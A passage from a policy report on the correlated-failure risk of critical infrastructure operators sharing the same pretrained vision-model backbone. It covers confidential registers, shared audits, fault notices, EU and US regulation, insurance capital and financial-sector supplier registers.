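| Confidential register of models | A sector's security centre or a national cyber agency | Which file reaches the most operators | For suppliers in finance, but apparently not for vision models in these industries |
| Shared audits | A testing institute that several operators pay | Weaknesses nobody has fixed yet | As research, not as a regular service |
| Fault notices | The publisher, the supplier or the register's host | How to attack systems still in use | For software, but rarely for weights |
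| Joint exercises | Industry bodies and cyber agencies | How long operators can manage without a model | For cyberattacks in general |
| Procurement rules | Operators buying together, or a regulator | Model names, if the contract is public | As voluntary advice, and partly as law for US power companies |

A register needs only a few facts about each system: the pretrained file it started from, whether the backbone is frozen, what the system does and whom to call. The host could then tell the railway that 14 other systems use file A, without naming their owners. (With only three members, even a count would give the others away.)

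Such a list would be valuable to an attacker choosing which model to target. Listing hashes instead of names gives little protection, because anyone can hash the popular files and look for matches. Members could instead combine each hash with a secret key that the host doesn't have:

code = H(secret key, hash of the file)

Two systems that started from the same file get the same code, so the host can count matches without knowing which file it is. Someone who steals the list learns little from the codes alone, though they could guess that the most common code belongs to a well-known backbone. A dishonest member with the key could decode all the codes. The host also can't forward a warning about a named file unless a member first converts the file's hash into a code.

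Shared audits can go unfunded even when they are worth the cost. Suppose a thorough search of file A for backdoors costs €200,000 and is worth €40,000 to each of 12 operators. The search is worth €480,000 to the group, but no operator would pay for it alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. Public money or a levy on members would solve this. The auditor should tell the publisher and the paying members about any weakness before anyone else, though a member might still leak it.

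Fault notices are hard to deliver because the publisher of a free model doesn't know who uses it. RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a commentary from a British defence institute, describes a comparable problem in ordinary software. In the 2025 Shai-Hulud attack, attackers compromised a handful of widely used packages and reached up to 25,000 projects. RUSI notes that such attacks can do a lot of damage before defenders know where to look. If a register existed, its host could notify everyone whose systems were built from the faulty file.

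A useful notice would give the file's full hash, the models known to derive from it, the conditions that cause the fault and a test for it. Timing the notice is harder than for software. A software company can often publish a fix with its warning, but an operator that replaces a frozen backbone has to train and test a new head, which may take months. The host could warn members privately before publishing the details, though operators outside the register would stay exposed in the meantime.

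Joint exercises already exist for cyberattacks. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the power grid, runs GridEx every two years, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs Cyber Europe. Neither exercise seems to have covered the sudden loss of a shared vision model. An exercise for the three companies could begin with a notice that file A is unsafe, and might reveal that the grid company and the railway were both counting on the same contractor for manual inspections.

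Buyers' contracts can require suppliers to name the pretrained model they use, report faults and allow testing. If several operators ask for the same terms, a supplier that refuses risks losing all of them as customers. But common rules can also make systems more alike. If a regulator approves only one audited pretrained model, the operators it oversees will all buy that one. Purchasing rules should therefore specify the tests a model must pass and leave the choice of model open. The names of the chosen models should go in a confidential annex, especially where public bodies have to publish their contracts.

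### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main safety duties to "high-risk" systems. One high-risk category, critical infrastructure, covers AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This category does not include railways or factories.

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and allows suppliers to provide robustness through backups and other redundancy. Where appropriate, suppliers must also take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial examples. These duties can cover flaws inherited from someone else's model, but they apply to each system separately, so a supplier can meet them without finding out who else uses the same backbone.

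The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and the other listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Two other EU laws cover some of the same systems. NIS2, a directive on the cybersecurity of important companies, applies to operators, generally those of medium size or larger. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to digital products on the market. The table shows how the three laws probably apply to the example systems and two others.

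| System | High-risk duties under the AI Act | NIS2 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: insulators, by drone | Probably not | Yes | The drone, but not a model the company trained for its own use |
| Grid: substation camera | If it guards the site; probably not if it only warns of faults | Yes | Yes |
| City: cameras controlling traffic lights | Yes | Road authorities, with some exceptions | Yes |
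| Railway: track, by train | Left to rail law | Yes | Purchased equipment only |
| Railway: level-crossing camera | Unclear, since it protects both road and rail users | Yes | Yes |
| Car: driver assistance | Left to vehicle law | The carmaker | No, vehicle law applies |
| Factory: metal parts | Probably not | Depends on what the factory makes | Purchased equipment only |
| Factory: robot alignment | Left to machinery law | Depends on what the factory makes | Yes |

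The "yes" entries for infrastructure apply only if the operator is also a "critical entity", according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines. Governments assign this status under a separate directive, so the same camera can be high-risk at one grid company and not at another. Operators don't have to tell suppliers that they have this status. They can instead use their purchasing documents to require compliance with the high-risk rules.

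The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples based on the draft guidelines, puts most inspection outside the category. It excludes predictive maintenance, software that checks photographs of newly installed electricity meters, and heating-plant patrol robots that can only detect problems. It includes cameras that guard electricity sites and systems that recognise heavy objects on weak bridges.

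The insulator system resembles the excluded examples, but it might still count as a safety component. According to McCann FitzGerald, the draft also includes systems that detect maintenance needs that could directly threaten the infrastructure's physical integrity, and a cracked insulator could drop a live cable. The Commission's examples are also hard to reconcile. Software that finds anomalies in grid data appears on both the included and excluded lists, depending on whether it supports critical functions or only informs an operator.

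For factory inspection, the European Parliament and Council specified that AI used only for aspects of quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. They also moved machinery to the group of products covered by their own laws. The Commission must add AI safety requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements would probably cover a camera that keeps a robot arm away from workers.

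The law classifies systems by use, so File A could face strict testing in a traffic-light system and none in the insulator or metal-parts system, even though a flaw in the file could affect all three.

### Old systems and open models

Many existing systems will be exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties for years. The duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after they begin. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Selling one unit before the duties begin also exempts later units of the same model, as long as the design stays the same.

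This could discourage repairs. If a supplier learns in 2029 that the backbone in its level-crossing camera is faulty, replacing it may count as a significant change, which would subject the camera to every high-risk duty that applies to it. The supplier would not trigger those duties by leaving the faulty backbone in place. The regulation doesn't specify how to treat a new backbone, so suppliers will need guidance.

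Publishers of free models have few duties under EU law. Suppliers of components for a high-risk AI system normally have to agree in writing to give its maker the information and technical access it needs, but the law exempts components released under a free and open-source licence unless they are general-purpose AI models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model usually has to generate text, speech, images or video to count as general-purpose. A backbone that produces only features probably doesn't count, so its publisher can probably use the exemption.

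The exemption depends on the licence, so publishers of any size can qualify. But not every downloadable model qualifies. Meta publishes DINOv3 under its own licence, which restricts some uses and may not count as open-source. The company that builds a high-risk system still has to meet Article 15, even if its upstream suppliers won't answer its questions.

The Act also creates some records that could reveal shared models. The technical file for a high-risk system must describe any pretrained systems its maker used. Critical-infrastructure systems also go into a national register, but entries don't have to name the pretrained model. An authority could ask for the technical files and compare them, but the Act doesn't require this, and the files cover only high-risk systems.

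### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

NIS2 covers more of the example systems because its scope depends on the operator. It applies to electricity companies, railways and road authorities, and to makers of machinery, electrical equipment, vehicles and certain other goods. It would cover a factory that makes car parts, but probably not one that makes metal shelves.

Operators under NIS2 must manage risks from their direct suppliers and report significant incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. A backbone downloaded for free has no supplier in the usual sense, and a missed crack may never look like a security incident. Operators could therefore meet both duties without catching a flaw in the backbone.

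Article 22 of NIS2 is one of the few provisions that address risks across operators. It allows EU countries, together with the Commission and ENISA, to assess the risks in a critical technology supply chain as a whole. They could assess widely shared vision models this way if they treat such models as technology products under the directive. The directive also encourages companies to share information about threats and weaknesses, but participation is voluntary.

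The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to check the components they use, including free ones, and to list at least the main ones in a software bill of materials. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell whoever maintains it, which could alert other users. Under the 2024 text, manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting from 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027.

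These duties clearly apply to an image-loading library. It is less clear whether they apply to a file of weights, since the Cyber Resilience Act defines software as computer code. A model's false association with wire fences may not count as a security vulnerability either. If a high-risk product meets the relevant requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act treats it as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but the product may still misread foggy images.

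### US guidance and grid standards

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the US guidance that comes closest to addressing this problem. CISA, the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, wrote it with other agencies from the US and six other countries. The guidance is voluntary and covers AI that helps run physical equipment.

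CISA advises operators to keep an inventory of AI components and to require suppliers to explain where their models come from. Suppliers should also report signs that a model can give improper advice or act inappropriately, much like a fault notice. Operators should be able to switch AI features off and return to ordinary automation or manual control. CISA suggests training staff to check a model's output against other sensors, such as temperature readings.

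All this would help each of the three companies individually. But the ten risks in CISA's main list don't include several operators depending on the same model. In that list, "AI dependency" means that staff rely too much on a system and lose their manual skills. For cooperation between organisations, CISA refers readers to a separate playbook on voluntary information sharing.

*AI Data Security*, guidance that the US National Security Agency published with CISA and others in May 2025, comes closer to addressing shared causes of failure. It warns that attackers can poison web datasets, for example by buying lapsed domains, and recommends hashes, signatures and records of where data came from. A publisher that follows this advice protects everyone who later uses its model, but the guidance doesn't help an operator find out who else uses that model.

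NERC's standards are binding, but they cover only the bulk power system. The main security rules in them apply to equipment whose loss or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. They might cover a substation camera that could disconnect a transformer, but they would not cover the drone system, because a planner reads its pictures weeks later.

One NERC standard requires power companies to plan for supplier risks when they buy equipment for their more important systems. Contracts should cover notice of security incidents, disclosure of known vulnerabilities and checks that software is genuine. These rules were written for computer systems in general, but an operator could apply the same terms to models.

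NERC has also studied how a coordinated attack on many small sites could add up to a serious one. A shared backbone poses a similar danger. Its information-sharing centre passes warnings between power companies, and NERC can issue alerts that companies have to answer. NERC could use an alert to ask every company whether it uses file A, but the alert would not reach the railway or the factory.

ARI wants the US president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with a lead agency, asset mapping and information sharing. Such an agency could connect industries that NERC can't. ARI also cites a warning from NIST, the US standards institute, that relying on the same model can make correlated failures more likely. The warning comes from a voluntary guide to generative AI, so a railway that uses ResNet has no duty to act on it.

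### Why insurers care

An insurer with many clients would notice a joint failure that each client saw only as its own loss. Suppose an insurer covers 100 factories, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of a €1 million claim caused by its vision system. EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to cover their losses in all but the worst year in 200.

| Share of claims with one common cause | Average yearly loss | Loss to plan for under the 1-in-200 rule | Chance of 100 claims at once |
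|---|---|---|---|
| None | €1 million | €4 million | Practically none |
| 30% | €1 million | €4 million | 1 in 333 per year |
| 60% | €1 million | €100 million | 1 in 167 per year |

The average stays the same, as with the 100 systems earlier, so the insurer may not see the risk in its past claims. The 1-in-200 rule also requires the same capital in the first two rows, though the second insurer could lose €100 million in one year. The third row requires 25 times as much capital as the second. An insurer can't tell which row it is in unless it knows which clients share a backbone.

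The CrowdStrike outage gave insurers a real example of correlated failure. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover 10 to 20 per cent.

Insurers could ask clients for their model inventories and charge more where many clients share a pretrained model. This would give companies a financial reason to choose a different one, which they otherwise lack. But insurers can also protect themselves by excluding losses from shared models. Lloyd's of London, for example, has required its cyber policies since 2023 to exclude certain state-backed attacks. A similar exclusion for shared models would leave the cost with operators and remove insurers' reason to collect the inventories.

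### What financial supervisors do

Financial supervisors have studied common models and suppliers for longer. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together supervisors from major economies, published a report on AI in November 2024. The dangers it identified included dependence on a few suppliers and the possibility that similar models could lead many firms to trade in the same way. In October 2025, it published another report on how supervisors could monitor AI use and where they lacked data.

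The supplier risk is much more similar to the risk in inspection than the trading risk, which has no close equivalent there. If many banks sell the same asset at once, its price falls and forces others to sell, but a grid operator missing a faulty insulator doesn't make a railway more likely to miss a broken rail.

The EU has also built a register of technology suppliers to the financial sector. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to list their contracts for technology services, including important subcontractors. Supervisors combine the lists to find the suppliers the sector most depends on, which no bank could do alone. In November 2025, they named 19 companies as critical and placed them under direct oversight.

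An energy regulator could copy this arrangement, but its register would have to list model files as well as suppliers. The financial register lists contracts, and an operator can download a free ResNet file without signing a supply contract.

### Cost, secrecy and volunteers

A company with good records could register 50 systems in a few days. Sealed cameras would take much longer, because the company would have to press each supplier for answers. The benefit of registration is also uncertain, because there is no confirmed case of a shared vision model disabling several infrastructure operators at once. A large compulsory scheme is therefore hard to justify, but a short list of files and contacts is easier to justify.

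Operators also have reasons not to contribute to a register. Its entries could leak, a regulator could use them as evidence against an operator, and competitors might learn which suppliers the operator uses. A voluntary scheme may therefore attract only the operators with the best records. Regulators could promise not to base penalties on the entries, as some aviation authorities do with voluntary safety reports, but they would also need a separate way to get information about serious failures.

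Rules that place duties on publishers could harm people who give models away. A researcher who has to answer questions from every power company may delete the model. Existing users would keep their copies, but nobody would be left to warn them about faults. The open-source exemptions avoid this, but each company that builds on the model has to do the same checks separately. Operators earn money from using the model, so they could instead pay for the audits and for someone to maintain it. A large company that publishes models as part of its business can reasonably do more, such as keeping a contact address for fault reports and announcing known flaws.
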